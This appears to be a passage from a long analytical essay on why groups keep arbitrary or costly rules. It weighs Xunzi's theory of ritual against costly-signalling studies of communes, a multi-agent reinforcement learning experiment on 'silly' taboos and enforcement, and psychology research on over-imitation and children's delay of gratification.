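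The value of silly rules also depends on what people get if they leave the group. In the model they can always go somewhere that gives them 0, but the alternative Xunzi had in mind was the struggle and poverty of chapter 19. Suppose life outside the group brings −0.3 per step. Then a member should stay as long as more than 20 per cent of the others are punishers. She should stay whether the share is 60 or 40 per cent, so silly rules would lower her reward without helping her decide whether to leave. The information would still be useful for smaller decisions, such as whether to lend a neighbour an ox, or for the one Chwe describes, whether to keep supporting the ruler.

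### Rules that work because they are costly

Dense silly rules help in the model only if they impose little burden. Another well-known explanation of rules without an evident purpose, which comes from biology, is that they help because they are burdensome. Gazelles that see a predator sometimes jump high into the air instead of running away. Amotz Zahavi argued that this is a reliable sign of fitness, because a gazelle in poor condition could not manage it. The anthropologists Richard Sosis and Candace Alcorta review attempts to explain religious ritual in the same way in *Signaling, Solidarity, and the Sacred* (2003). Groups that share work and food attract people who want the food without the work. Anybody can promise to work, but giving up alcohol, meat and marriage is better evidence of commitment, because a free-rider would hardly bother to do it.

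Suppose a free-rider would get benefits worth 5 a year from joining a commune, and a committed member would get benefits worth 12. If the commune's restrictions cost each person 8, the free-rider stays away and the committed member joins and is better off by 4. Restrictions that cost 1 would keep out neither, and restrictions that cost 13 would keep out both. Sosis argues that although the restrictions may take both people the same number of hours, believers see them as less of a burden or expect more in return, perhaps in the afterlife.

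Sosis and Alcorta use the spread of Islam in Africa as an illustration. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger argued that daily prayer, fasting, abstaining from alcohol and the pilgrimage to Mecca helped Muslim traders establish a reputation for honesty. Traders who trusted one another could give more credit, which made long-distance trade easier.

In the 2018 model, everyone watches the bystander to see whether he would enforce a rule, whereas in the costly-signalling account, everyone watches the person who follows the rule to see how committed he is. The two explanations also have opposite implications for a group with a silly rule that takes almost no effort. The costly-signalling account implies that the rule is useless until the group makes it harder to follow, but in the 2018 model, making enforcement harder drives the punishers away.

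### The evidence from communes

In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Sosis and Bressler tested the costly-signalling account on 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States, 30 religious and 53 secular. Communes are a good test because their members share the work, and a commune with too many free-riders will break up. Using 37 secondary sources, Sosis and Bressler counted how many of 22 kinds of requirement each commune imposed. These included bans on coffee, tobacco, jewellery and owning photographs, as well as celibacy, fasting and giving up one's belongings.

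Religious communes imposed an average of 7 requirements and secular ones 3. Communes with more requirements lasted longer, even after the researchers controlled for population and revenue. When they analyzed the two types separately, they detected this relationship only among the religious communes.

The findings for the religious communes support costly signalling, but they would fit the 2018 model almost as well. Sosis and Bressler counted requirements without weighting them, so a ban on coffee adds as much to a commune's total as celibacy does, and the total is close to a measure of density. Members of a commune with ten rules have more chances to see who objects to violations than members of a commune with two, even if all ten rules are easy to follow. Separating the explanations would require comparing communes with many trivial rules to communes with a few severe ones.

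The direction of cause is uncertain too. A commune that lasts fifty years has more time to add rules than one that fails in its second year. Historians also tend to write more about communes that lasted, so the 37 sources are more likely to record those communes' rules.

Sosis found that religious communes were about four times as likely as secular ones to survive in any given year, but later work casts some doubt on whether religion itself made the difference. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, studied 454 modern American communes between 1995 and 2000 and found no significant direct effect of religion on survival once they controlled for other factors. Survival varied with a commune's size, its age and whether it owned its land.

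This result is weaker evidence against Sosis and Bressler than it looks. Bader and colleagues recorded whether a commune had a religious path but didn't count its rules about diet or dress, and five years is a short time. They also took their communes from a voluntary directory that leaves out traditional monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a strict Protestant group that holds property in common. These are the communities where one would first look for costly rules and long survival.

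An experiment by Sosis and Bradley Ruffle on Israeli kibbutzim gives more direct evidence that rituals matter when others can see them. Two anonymous members of the same kibbutz could each take money from an envelope containing 100 shekels. If they asked for more than 100 between them, both got nothing. Otherwise the researchers increased whatever was left by half and divided it equally between them. If both members took nothing, each received 75 shekels. But each extra shekel a member took reduced his share of the remainder by only 0.75 shekels, so a selfish player would take as much as he thought he could without pushing the total over 100.

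Members of religious kibbutzim took less than members of secular ones, and religious men took the least. Religious men, unlike religious women, have to pray together three times a day. Sosis and Alcorta report that the men who went to synagogue less than daily took about as much as the women, which suggests that shared belief alone does not explain the difference. The men who attend daily may simply be more cooperative to begin with, although this is less likely when prayer is required of all men than when it is voluntary. The experiment does not show whether daily prayer works as a costly signal, as a source of common knowledge of the kind Chwe describes, or in some other way.

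The secular communes remain the hardest case for both accounts. A free-rider should dislike giving up coffee whether the ban comes from God or a committee, and a member can watch who enforces it in either case. The reason may be statistical. If the average was 3 rules, few secular communes can have had many, and a small range makes a relationship hard to detect. Sosis and Alcorta prefer an explanation by the anthropologist Roy Rappaport. He thought that treating a convention as sacred hides that it is arbitrary, and that religious claims are stable because nobody can disprove them. A secular commune has to justify its ban on coffee, and members who find the reasons unconvincing may stop obeying it, or leave.

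If Rappaport is right, Xunzi's rites would hold together the common people, whose beliefs he thought mistaken, more than his gentlemen. He wanted educated people to keep up the rain prayer as an embellishment, and he called it unfortunate to consider such ceremonies supernatural. His gentlemen would therefore keep their rites much as the secular communes kept theirs, without the sacred backing that seems to have made demanding rules effective. He could reply that a gentleman has other reasons to keep the rites, beginning with his grief for the dead, which he feels without needing any proof.

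## Arbitrary rules as practice in enforcement

Someone who objects to a yellow suit at a funeral gives the other mourners evidence that people enforce the rules here. She also gets practice, so she may notice the next violation sooner and find it easier to speak up. The 2018 model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cannot show an effect of practice, because its punishers never miss a violation. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, simulated agents that all have to learn how to punish from scratch. Groups with a silly rule learned to punish sooner than groups without one, and they then learned sooner to keep the rule that mattered.

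### A food that does its harm later

The important rule in the simulation is a ban on a food that makes agents worse off long after they eat it. People have had to solve similar problems. A diet based on maize that hasn't been soaked in an alkaline solution damages health in the long run, and many cultures that depend on maize soak it, often without knowing why. Tracing the illness to the maize is a credit-assignment problem that one person could hardly solve alone.

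The agents live in a 33-by-12 grid world where berries of 24 colours grow. Berries of every colour are worth 4 points, and they grow back so fast that agents hardly compete for them. Pink berries are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats one, each berry it eats is worth 1 point instead of 4. Agents cannot see whether they or others have been poisoned.

An agent that eats one berry every five steps earns 800 points over an episode of 1,000 steps if it stays healthy. If it eats a pink berry at the start, it earns 80 points in the first 100 steps and 180 in the other 900, a total of 260. The agent has strong reason to avoid pink berries but is unlikely to learn this, because the pink berry itself brings the usual 4 points and the agent eats about 20 others before the poison works. A pink berry eaten in the last 100 steps of an episode does no harm, which makes the connection even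 harder to learn.

Each population has 12 agents, and the program picks 8 of them at random for each episode. Every agent has its own neural network, which starts with random settings and receives only an image of the 15-by-15 area around the agent. The agents can turn, step and fire a "punishing beam" at a neighbour. They start without any notion of a rule or a penalty. Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

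- **No rules.** Agents may eat anything. Five populations trained in this condition.
- **Important rule.** Eating a pink berry is taboo, which means that others can profit from punishing the eater. Fifteen populations trained in this condition.
- **Silly rule.** Eating a pink berry is taboo, and so is eating a harmless berry of one other colour. Another fifteen populations trained in this condition.

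An agent that eats a taboo berry appears in a different colour to the other agents but not to itself. The researchers call such an agent marked. By marking agents, they supply the group's classification scheme, the shared division of actions into punishable and not punishable, and leave enforcement to the agents. They compare this to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" could publicly label acts as unlawful and ordinary citizens could then take an outlaw's property without consequences.

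### What a punishment costs

The punisher loses 20 points for firing the beam at a neighbour, and the neighbour loses 35. If the neighbour is marked, the punisher also gains 35 points, in effect taking them from the offender. The hit then removes the mark.

| | Punisher | Target | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| The target is unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

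An agent that cannot tell whether its target is marked gains on average only if the chance of a mark exceeds 20/35, or about 57 per cent. The chase also takes time. The 15 points are worth fewer than four berries, so an agent that eats a berry every five steps should give up a chase that would take more than 18 steps.

Enforcement has to come before compliance because agents gain from breaking the rule when punishment is unlikely. Leaving the poison aside, a taboo berry brings 4 points and a hit takes away 35, so an agent gains on average from eating the berry as long as the chance of a hit is below 4/35, or about 11 per cent. While the agents are still unskilled at punishing, they have little reason to learn which berries to avoid.

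Every punishment, even a correct one, lowers the group's total score. A poisoned agent loses 3 points on each berry it eats, so the group regains the 20 points lost if the punishment spares one agent seven berries' worth of poisoning. At one berry every five steps, that takes 35 steps. Punishing an agent for eating the harmless taboo berry prevents no poisoning, so it can make up for the lost points only by making the agents better at enforcing the rule about pink berries.

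### Punishing comes before complying

Agents in the no-rules condition never learned to avoid the poison, and the share of time they spent poisoned never fell during training. The training method probably made the problem harder. Each network learned from stretches of 100 steps, and the poison takes 100 steps to work, so a pink berry and the damage it did would hardly ever have appeared in the same stretch.

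In both conditions with taboos, agents soon spent less time poisoned than agents in the condition without rules. Being punished soon after eating a berry gives an agent's network a penalty to associate with that berry. After the early learning period, the groups with taboos also had higher total reward than the groups without, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

The agents consistently learned first to stop hitting unmarked neighbours, which quickly raised the group's total score because each such hit lowered it by 55 points. They then hit marked neighbours more often as they got better at catching them. Later, both punishments and the eating of taboo berries declined. Since the agents were eating fewer of the berries, the drop in punishments was not only a result of their clearing one another's marks faster.

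At first, the populations with the silly rule as a second taboo ate more taboo berries than those with one taboo, because there were twice as many to eat. Their agents also punished one another more. Later they ate fewer taboo berries in total, although their world still contained twice as many.

Köster and colleagues explain this by a difference between enforcing a rule and complying with it. Whichever rule was broken, a punisher notices the offender's changed colour, gives chase, aims and fires. Compliance has to be learned rule by rule, because learning that eating green berries leads to punishment doesn't teach an agent to avoid pink ones. If all colours are equally common and untrained agents eat whatever is nearest, one in 24 of the berries they eat is forbidden when there is one taboo, and one in 12 when there are two. With two taboos, the group therefore gets the same amount of practice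 at punishing in about half the time. Once its members punish reliably, they soon punish any agent that eats a pink berry.

This benefit would not appear in a model like the Hawk–Dove game, where players pick "fight" or "yield" from a list and carry out the choice perfectly. A second taboo could only do harm there. In DeepMind's summary of the study, Koster and colleagues say that the result is possible only because their agents have to learn how to enforce rules and comply with them.

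### How long the gain lasts

The researchers divided the training run of about a billion steps, or a million episodes, into ten equal time bins and compared the total reward of the silly-rule and important-rule groups in each. The silly-rule groups earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth bins, roughly from step 300 million to step 600 million. The *t* statistics, with 28 degrees of freedom, were 3.94, 3.26 and 2.43 (*p* = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022). Because running ten tests raises the chance of a false positive, the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which lowered the significance threshold to *p* < 0.005. Only the differences in the fourth and fifth bins remained significant.

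These differences are large compared with the variation between populations. A *t* of 3.94 with fifteen populations on each side means the averages are about 1.4 standard deviations apart. An earlier manuscript from April 2021, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, reports the same three test results for different bins. These are the third, fourth and fifth bins in its text, but the third, fourth and sixth in the bracketed statistics. The published version is consistent and is the one to use. The discrepancy affects the timing of the gain but not its size.

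The 2021 manuscript states more openly than the published article that the silly rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, although it helped agents avoid poison throughout. The manuscript's possible explanations are the continuing burden of a rule with no material use and clumsy ways of avoiding poison, such as moving more slowly in general. It says these drawbacks weigh strongly against the usefulness of silly rules in the real world.

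A group might therefore do best to keep a silly rule while its members are learning and drop it afterwards. Human groups have no clear point at which to drop it, because children and newcomers keep arriving. But a child born into an established village does not have the agents' problem, because the adults already know how to enforce the rules and will react to a dangerous mistake with or without a silly rule to practise on, whereas all 12 agents start out incompetent together.

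A better reason to keep silly rules is that they help children learn to enforce rules. In a village where everyone avoids the poisonous berry, a young person never sees a violation and never learns to deal with one. When the older people die, nobody may know how. Silly rules can provide this practice only if people sometimes break them. Table manners are well suited to this, because children break them daily without much harm and older children enjoy pointing it out. Older children have presumably corrected Xunzi's young man, who does not dare to eat before his elders, in this way.

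A second important rule would give as much practice in enforcement as a silly one and would also prevent some harm. The 2021 manuscript argues that important rules are hard to add because somebody has to discover what causes the harm, whereas a group can make up a silly rule whenever it needs one. This argument is good for poisons that nobody has identified, but weaker for a group that already knows of dangers it does little about, as with friends who drive over the speed limit.

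### Is practice really the cause?

If practice explains the result, populations that punish more early on should suffer less from poison later. Köster and colleagues compared how often each population punished in the first 200 million steps with how long its agents spent poisoned in the next 200 million. The correlation was strong among the fifteen populations with one taboo (*r* = −0.79, *p* = 0.0004) but weak among the fifteen with a silly rule (*r* = −0.39, *p* = 0.15). With so few populations, the weak correlation is compatible with a strong link or with none. The 2021 manuscript had reported a correlation of −0.5 for the silly-rule populations (*p* = 0.057).

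The link is clearest in the groups that had no silly rule. One plausible reason, also from the earlier manuscript, is that the silly-rule populations all punished a great deal, which left little variation for a correlation to detect. The link may also not be causal, because some populations may have learned faster in general, and so punished well early and avoided poison well later.

The researchers also tested agents individually. They copied each agent at 20 points in training and put it in a small, otherwise empty room facing a pink berry, the other taboo berry, one of four ordinary berries or a marked agent. They measured how many steps the agent took to eat the berry or fire at the marked agent, stopping after 30. The agents did not learn during these tests. Silly-rule agents were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the pink berry than agents trained with one taboo.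 No-rules agents did not learn to avoid the pink berry.

The tests rule out the possibility that agents ate less poison only because their neighbours got in the way, but they show less about the effect of practice. The correlation between early punishing and later avoidance was again strong with one taboo (*r* = −0.86) and weaker with a silly rule (*r* = −0.46, *p* = 0.085), and a population of quick learners would also do well when tested alone.

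The best evidence for the mechanism is still the comparison between conditions, because the experimenters decided which populations had the silly rule. A more direct test would give one-taboo agents extra sessions chasing marked neighbours, without adding a second taboo. If they then learned to avoid pink berries as fast as the silly-rule agents did, practice would be the whole explanation.

### What the experiment held fixed

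Köster and colleagues did not vary the size of the group, the number of berries or the delay of the poison. They note that 12 agents are too few to represent a human society and that the assumption that larger groups would behave the same way needs testing. A larger group might gain less from extra practice, because more neighbours would catch a violator sooner even if each was clumsy at enforcing the rules.

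Banning one harmless berry barely reduces the agents' food when there are 24 colours, but it would halve their safe food if there were only three colours and one was poisonous. More bans would give the agents more practice, but also more colours to learn and more punishments at 20 points each. A given world probably has a best number of silly rules, and finding it would require experiments with more than one such rule.

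The delay matters because the pink-berry taboo protects agents from a harm they cannot learn to avoid alone. If the poison acted at once, an agent could learn to avoid pink berries without a taboo, and both taboos might only waste points. If it took 1,000 steps to act, the episode would end first and the berry would be harmless. The silly rule can help only when the poison acts before the episode ends but too late for any individual to trace the harm to the berry.

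Unlike Vinitsky and colleagues, Köster and colleagues wrote the rules themselves, so that they could change the set of rules and watch the effect on learning.

A more serious limitation is that the agents get 35 points for punishing. The researchers acknowledge that this is a "hefty reward" and that they have not shown that punishment would evolve. A mourner who objects to a man's yellow suit gets no such points. Her reward might be satisfaction or other people's approval, and the researchers let the points stand for either. It is disputed how many people feel such a reward. *Human and nonhuman norms* reports that experiments with economic games suggest people will pay to punish strangers, but that researchers disagree considerably about how far this holds outside such games and outside Western societies.

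The design also builds in the transfer of enforcement from one rule to the other. A marked agent looks the same whether it ate the pink berry or the harmless one, so a punisher doesn't need to know which rule was broken, or even that there are two. The agents learn one skill and practise it on two kinds of offender. People have no such marks to go by. Learning to spot an arrow with the wrong feathers teaches a newcomer among the Awá nothing about what counts as cheating in the division of meat.

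Skill at enforcement can also serve bad rules. Agents that are good at hitting marked neighbours would enforce a ban on a nourishing berry just as efficiently, so a group that has practised on silly rules should be able to establish a harmful one faster than a group that has not.

### Do people carry enforcement from one norm to another?

The psychologists Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, tested whether watching people punish some violations changes how an observer would punish other violations. They studied metanorms, the informal rules about how to react when somebody breaks a rule. The 314 participants, all from Quebec, read short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a parent swearing in a daycare. They rated how inappropriate each behaviour was and said what they would do if they saw it: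 nothing, talk about the person behind their back, avoid them in future, or make a derogatory remark to them.

After judging 17 such scenarios, each participant went through 22 new ones, guessing how an earlier participant had reacted and then seeing that person's actual answer. The researchers had picked the answers so that in 15 of the 22 cases, one group saw gossip, a second saw avoidance and a third saw confrontation. All three groups then judged the original 17 scenarios again. They had not seen anyone else react to those 17, so they could not just copy what they had seen.

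Participants shifted slightly towards the punishment they had seen. For a typical participant, the estimated probability of choosing gossip rose from 2.55 to 5.97 per cent in the group that had watched gossip, and by about one percentage point in the other two groups. Among participants who had watched confrontation, the probability of confronting the offender rose from 1.00 to 1.64 per cent. This rise was significantly bigger than in the avoidance group, but not significantly bigger than in the gossip group. At the start, participants had chosen to do nothing in 73 per cent of cases.

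This modestly supports one part of the mechanism. People seem to learn something about enforcement that is not tied to a particular rule, and they can apply it to violations they have not seen anyone punish. But participants changed what they said they would do, and nobody tested whether they became better at doing it. They also watched punishment rather than practising it. All three groups became somewhat more punitive, perhaps from watching punishment, but no group saw only inaction, so answering the same questions twice could also have contributed. The sample was about 93 per cent women, mostly white and well educated, and came from a culture that is fairly tolerant of rule-breaking.

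On average, participants rated the behaviour as no more inappropriate after seeing others punish, although ratings rose by 0.23 on the seven-point scale in cases where someone had switched from doing nothing to punishing. This fits the claim that people can learn how to enforce rules separately from which rules to enforce.

Human enforcement also varies much more than the agents' beam does. Désilets and colleagues cite a survey of 57 countries in which people in Canada and the United States generally thought letting a violation pass was more appropriate than punishing it, while people in 26 countries favoured verbal confrontation. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* found that people choose between confronting offenders and punishing them indirectly according to what they could gain by changing the offender's behaviour, how likely he is to retaliate, and how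 they feel. An agent in the simulation does not risk retaliation, because a victim who fires back at an unmarked punisher only loses another 20 points.

Research on children raises a different doubt. Psychologists often have a puppet break a conventional rule in front of a child and watch how the child responds. *The emergence of human prosociality* treats enforcement by an unaffected child as a sign that the child cares about the group's way of doing things for its own sake. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes offers a simpler explanation, that early enforcement builds on early compliance. On her account, children find approved behaviour pleasant because they see it more often, while unfamiliar behaviour is unpleasant and makes them unfriendly.

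In the simulation, agents learn to punish before they learn to comply. The two orders are compatible, since a child also learns to comply from older people who already enforce the rules. But if Heyes is right about the cause, practice in enforcing one rule would not carry over to others, contrary to what Köster and colleagues suppose. Someone who has always seen men take their hats off in church would be annoyed by a man who kept his on, but would be no more likely to notice a merchant using false weights.

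Whole societies may offer some evidence of transfer. Psychologists call a society "tight" if it has strong norms and sanctions across many areas of life, and Köster and colleagues see a resemblance between such societies and their result. Practice in enforcing one norm would produce a tight society if it made people better at enforcing all norms, but so would a shared danger, such as frequent war, that made people stricter about everything.

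People also differ from the agents in how they come to comply. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo) reports four series of online experiments with 14,034 English-speaking participants. In the baseline experiments, 55 to 70 per cent followed an arbitrary rule that cost them something, although they were alone and anonymous and breaking the rule hurt nobody. The agents have no such respect for rules and learn each taboo by being punished. A mother can also tell her child not to eat the pink berries, which no agent in the simulation can do. If most people will keep a rule once they know it, a group needs reliable punishment mainly for the rest, so it gains less from a silly rule that makes its punishment more accurate.

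## How ritual practice changes the person who performs it

More than half of the participants in Gächter and colleagues' experiments followed a pointless rule when nobody was watching. Xunzi thought people could learn to follow important rules even when nobody was watching. He expected years of practice to change what people wanted as well as how they behaved, until they enjoyed doing what ritual prescribed. In a game such as Hawk–Dove, by contrast, a rule changes how people act while their wants stay fixed.

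### From restraint to enjoyment

Chapter 1 of the *Xunzi*, an exhortation to learning, describes how the gentleman trains his eyes not to want to see what is not right, and trains his ears, mouth and mind in the same way. Translators disagree about the result, though in both of the main versions he no longer has to hold himself back. In Tavor's version, in *Xunzi's Theory of Ritual Revisited* (2013), the gentleman's eyes take greater pleasure in the five colours, as though training had sharpened his senses. In the version given by Watson and others, he loves what is right more than he loves the five colours.

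This seems to contradict chapter 22, where people keep their desires and change only how they act on them. The two chapters are consistent if they describe different stages. Lewis (2020), in *Xunzi's Ritual Program as a Response to Han Feizi's Criticism of Confucianism*, explains that a learner first uses his sense of approval to check his desires, and values these judgements more as he keeps to them. For example, a boy lets his grandfather eat first because he thinks he should, and years later he would not enjoy his dinner if he started before his grandfather.

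In chapter 1, Xunzi compares the change to steaming straight wood and bending it into a wheel. The wood does not straighten again even when it dries in the sun. In chapter 23 he prescribes the same treatment to straighten warped wood, again with a lasting result. But later in chapter 1 he says that learning stops only at death, and that anyone who gives it up is no better than a beast. A wheel needs no further steaming, so he may have thought the change less permanent than the comparison suggests.

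In chapter 2, Xunzi wants ritual to govern what a man eats and wears, how he enters a room and how he measures his steps. He also promises that a man who controls his *qi* (vital energy) by the measure of goodness will outlive Ancestor Peng, who was legendary for his long life. Tavor reads this as advertising. Wealthy people of the time were taking up breathing exercises, gymnastics and sexual techniques that promised health and longevity, and on his reading Xunzi offered ritual as a better technique that also served society. The manuals Tavor compares with Xunzi come from tombs of the second century BCE, after Xunzi's death, so his argument depends on the ideas being older than the tombs. Chapter 2 is good evidence for the more modest claim that Xunzi expected character to change through bodily habit as well as through argument.

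Habit alone would not satisfy Xunzi. Lewis distinguishes practice (*xi* 習), which makes the movements easy, from reflection (*si* 思), which gives the performer an understanding of what they express. His example is the handshake, which the Covid-19 pandemic turned from a courtesy into a sign of disregard for other people's health. Someone who had thought about what a greeting is for could have found another way to show respect instead of continuing to offer his hand out of habit.

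### Giving grief a measure

The mourning rites show most clearly how ritual is meant to affect feeling. Xunzi writes in chapter 19 that ritual trims what is too long and stretches what is too short. The 25-month mourning period for a parent sets a limit for sons who would mourn forever and keeps in mourning those who would forget by evening. A fixed end date can regulate their behaviour in this way, but Xunzi wanted the rites to change their feelings too.

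Xunzi describes how, in the funeral rite, the family adorns the body, moves it farther away in stages and slowly returns to ordinary life. Without adornment, he says, the corpse becomes ugly and people stop grieving for it. If it stays too near, they grow used to it and then careless. The rite therefore controls what the mourners see and how far they stand from the body when their feelings are most likely to fail or run out of control. It keeps the dead man in front of the forgetful son in a form that the son can mourn.

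Xunzi may expect too much of mourning rites. A son with no affection for his father could wear coarse clothes for 25 months and feel only boredom, and his neighbours could not tell. The rite can do more for a son who is fond of his father but easily distracted. Xunzi claims that grief for a parent comes naturally, which suggests he thought the second kind of son was much more common.

### Teachers and the danger of copying sages

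People do not start out with good habits, so they need to learn them from someone else. In chapter 8 Xunzi says that a person without a teacher or a model will praise inborn nature, while a person who has them will praise accumulated effort. Chapter 1 sets out a course of study that begins with reciting the classics and ends with ritual.

Xunzi's student Han Feizi thought that copying the sages was dangerous. He told the story of Lord Zikuai, who heard that the sages of old had handed their states to worthy ministers, so he handed his to a minister named Zizhi. Zizhi governed so badly that a neighbouring state conquered it, and Zikuai died. Lewis, following an essay by Hutton, connects this with a point by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A temperate man can stand next to a buffet and chat, but a glutton who wants to become temperate would do better to stay away from the food than to copy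 him.

Hutton answers that beginners should have their own model, made up of "less heroic and more homely actions". Lewis argues that Xunzi's ritual already provides one. A student starts with greetings and table manners and reaches court ceremony, if at all, only after long preparation. Xunzi says even a lame turtle can go a thousand *li* (several hundred kilometres) if it keeps taking steps.

A teacher can adjust the practice to the student, for example by keeping the glutton away from feasts. Lewis concedes that this only moves the difficulty to finding a good teacher, because a complete novice cannot tell a good one from a bad one. He replies that every kind of training carries this risk, and that athletes still use coaches even though some are incompetent. This is a fair defence of training in general, but it is weaker for Xunzi's kind, which is supposed to change what the student wants.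 An athlete with a bad coach will notice that he keeps losing, but a student whose teacher has trained him to admire the wrong things may be pleased with the result.

### What the foraging agents learn instead

In the berry experiment by Köster and colleagues, an agent first learns much as Xunzi's student does, through correction by others. When it eats a taboo berry, a neighbour fires at it and it loses 35 points, which makes its network less likely to choose that colour again. Xunzi's student reaches for a dish before his elders, his teacher rebukes him, and next time he waits.

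The agents even appear to have internalised the rule, since they still left the pink berry uneaten when tested alone. But they were not learning during those tests, and they cannot trace the poison to the pink berries. An agent that kept learning among neighbours who had stopped punishing would presumably drift back to eating them, as if Xunzi's bent wood had straightened once the steam was gone.

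In the games from earlier sections, when fighting does little harm, a junior who faces a determined senior gets 1 by fighting and 0 by yielding, so he fights unless somebody fines him more than 1. Guilt that lowers his payoff by more than 1 would also make him yield, even when nobody is watching. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents have an internal penalty of this kind. With such a penalty, the junior still gets 0 for yielding and has a reason to resent the rule. Now suppose his wants change, so that he has learned to enjoy deferring and the enjoyment is worth 1.5 to him. He yields willingly and is better off than if both had fought. Chapter 1 describes a person like this.

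The same arithmetic shows why such training is risky. A junior who enjoys deferring will call the rule fair even if it gives him no goods, so his contentment is no longer evidence that it treats him well. Xunzi insists that ritual must feed and clothe people, which offers some protection because an outsider can check whether they have food and clothes.

The agents and the student also differ in what they carry from one rule to the next. Practice on the harmless taboo berry makes an agent better at catching others who eat the pink one, but no better at resisting that berry. Xunzi expects the student who has learned to wait at table to be slower to seize his neighbour's land, because he has become a more restrained person. At the start of chapter 2, Xunzi also tells anyone who sees something bad in another person to look anxiously for it in his own conduct.

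The comparison between Xunzi's ritual and the berry experiment still holds in one respect. In both, following rules with little at stake builds an ability that later helps with rules that matter much more. A boy who reaches for a dish too early is embarrassed for a minute, while a minister who reaches for the throne too early may start a war, so it makes sense to practise restraint at meals first. But the berry experiment used artificial agents, so it cannot show whether practising at meals makes people more restrained elsewhere.

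### Children who copy too much

Human children, at least, seem ready for this kind of training. Psychologists use the term over-imitation for copying actions that plainly don't help with the task and that nobody has required. They first observed it in three- and four-year-olds who watched an adult get a reward out of a transparent box. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) describes how children copied even the steps they could see were useless, while chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skipped them.

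Speidel, Zimmermann and Green (2021) found that between the ages of two and a half and five, older children over-imitated more. This suggests that children don't copy useless steps only because they misunderstand the box, since they would then stop as they grew more competent. The researchers attribute the increase partly to the growth of basic cognitive abilities. Faithful copying is hard, and a toddler may leave out a useless step because he has forgotten it.

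Another explanation is that the child takes the useless step for a norm, part of how things are done here. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) concluded that their results favoured this account over the idea that children are confused about causes. Children also enforce such steps. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes cites experiments in which three-year-olds protested "No, it does not go like this!" when a puppet failed to do what an adult had done.

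*Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016) found that both children and adults over-imitated when they did not know they were in an experiment and had no interaction with the person they copied, which makes a purely social explanation harder to accept. The paper suggests that people may copy everything first and work out later what matters. Studies disagree about what happens when copying has a downside. In some experiments children kept copying, but Keupp and others reported in 2016 that preschoolers copied useless actions less when doing so meant a material loss. If the tendency weakens as the burden grows, it would explain table manners better than three years of mourning.

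In a 2021 study of two processes in over-imitation, preschool children copied a kind model and an unkind one equally often. They preferred the kind model only when they knew that the task had more than one solution. So a child who has seen only one way of doing something will learn it from anybody. This supports Xunzi's view that the choice of teacher matters, and makes it unlikely that the child could make that choice.

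### Games that teach waiting

In *Rituals improve children's ability to delay gratification*, Rybanska and colleagues (2018) tested whether ritual practice improves self-control. They studied 107 children in Slovakia and 103 in Vanuatu, nearly eight years old on average. Vanuatu is a Pacific island country where custom and ceremony play a much larger part in daily life than in Slovakia.

The researchers assigned each child at random to one of three groups. Two groups left class twice a week for three months to play games in circles of eight to ten. The children started and stopped on a signal, or learned a response and then had to do the opposite. Both groups played the same games, but the adults told the ritual group that "it has always been done this way" or that these were the rules, and gave no purpose. They told the instrumental group that the games would teach them to dance, or teach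 them about animals. The third group stayed in class.

Before and after the three months, the researchers ran two tests. In the first, children had to touch their toes when told to touch their head, and the reverse, which takes attention, memory and self-control. In the second, a child could eat one piece of candy at once or get three by waiting for the experimenter, who came back after 15 minutes. (To separate the effect of the games from that of practice on the tests, only 124 of the children took the tests beforehand.)

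Both playing groups did better than the children who stayed in class, and the ritual group did best. Between the ritual and instrumental groups, η², the share of the variation in scores associated with group membership, was 0.24 for the first test and 0.16 for waiting. If the groups were equal in size, 0.16 means that the ritual group's average was nearly 0.9 standard deviations higher. The pattern was the same in both countries. The abilities that the first test measures mediated more than half of the effect of the ritual wording on waiting.

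This is the best evidence here for Xunzi's kind of transfer, because the games had nothing to do with candy and the children carried over their own restraint rather than skill at correcting others. But the effects look too large. The difference in waiting time between the ritual group and the children who stayed in class had an η² of 0.49, or about two standard deviations, which would be extraordinary for any school programme. Yet the average waiting time of all the children rose only from 8.9 to 10.1 minutes. If the three groups were about equal in size and the class group did not change, the two playing groups gained about 1.8 minutes each, while the published effect sizes imply five or more. Either the children who stayed in class became much less patient over the three months or the effect sizes are too high.

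Other explanations are possible even if the numbers are right. The researcher who supervised every session knew which group was which. The children also played in small groups, and one lively or unruly group could shift the scores of ten children at once. A child who has heard for three months that rules must be followed may also treat waiting for the candy as one more instruction to obey. That would be obedience to particular adults, and it might not last once those adults were gone.

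A related attempt had mixed results. *Evaluating a Board Game Designed to Promote Young Children's Delay of Gratification* (2020) describes two trials in which preschoolers played either a game that rewarded waiting or a control game. In the first, with 48 children, those who played the waiting game then waited longer for a treat than the control group, though the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.047). In the second, with 50 slightly younger children, they did not wait longer. Children in both trials got better at waiting within the game, so the second trial shows that this skill does not necessarily carry over outside it. Neither trial compared ritual with explanation, so they do not test the main claim of Rybanska and colleagues.

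Even a perfect replication would support only half of Xunzi's theory. A child who waits for three pieces of candy still wants candy as much as before and has found a better way to get it. This fits chapter 22, where people regulate how they pursue their desires, but not chapter 1, where the desires themselves change. The children also did best when nobody gave them reasons, so the study does not show that reflection adds anything to practice.

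### Do people need a special faculty for norms?

Many researchers believe that children learn norms so readily because they evolved to do so. In 2006, the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people inherit two mechanisms. One detects the norms around them and works out what those norms require. The other stores the norms and makes people want to follow them and punish violators. Sripada and Stich pointed out that every society has norms, that norms matter greatly, that children grasp them early, and that people follow them even when they have nothing to gain.

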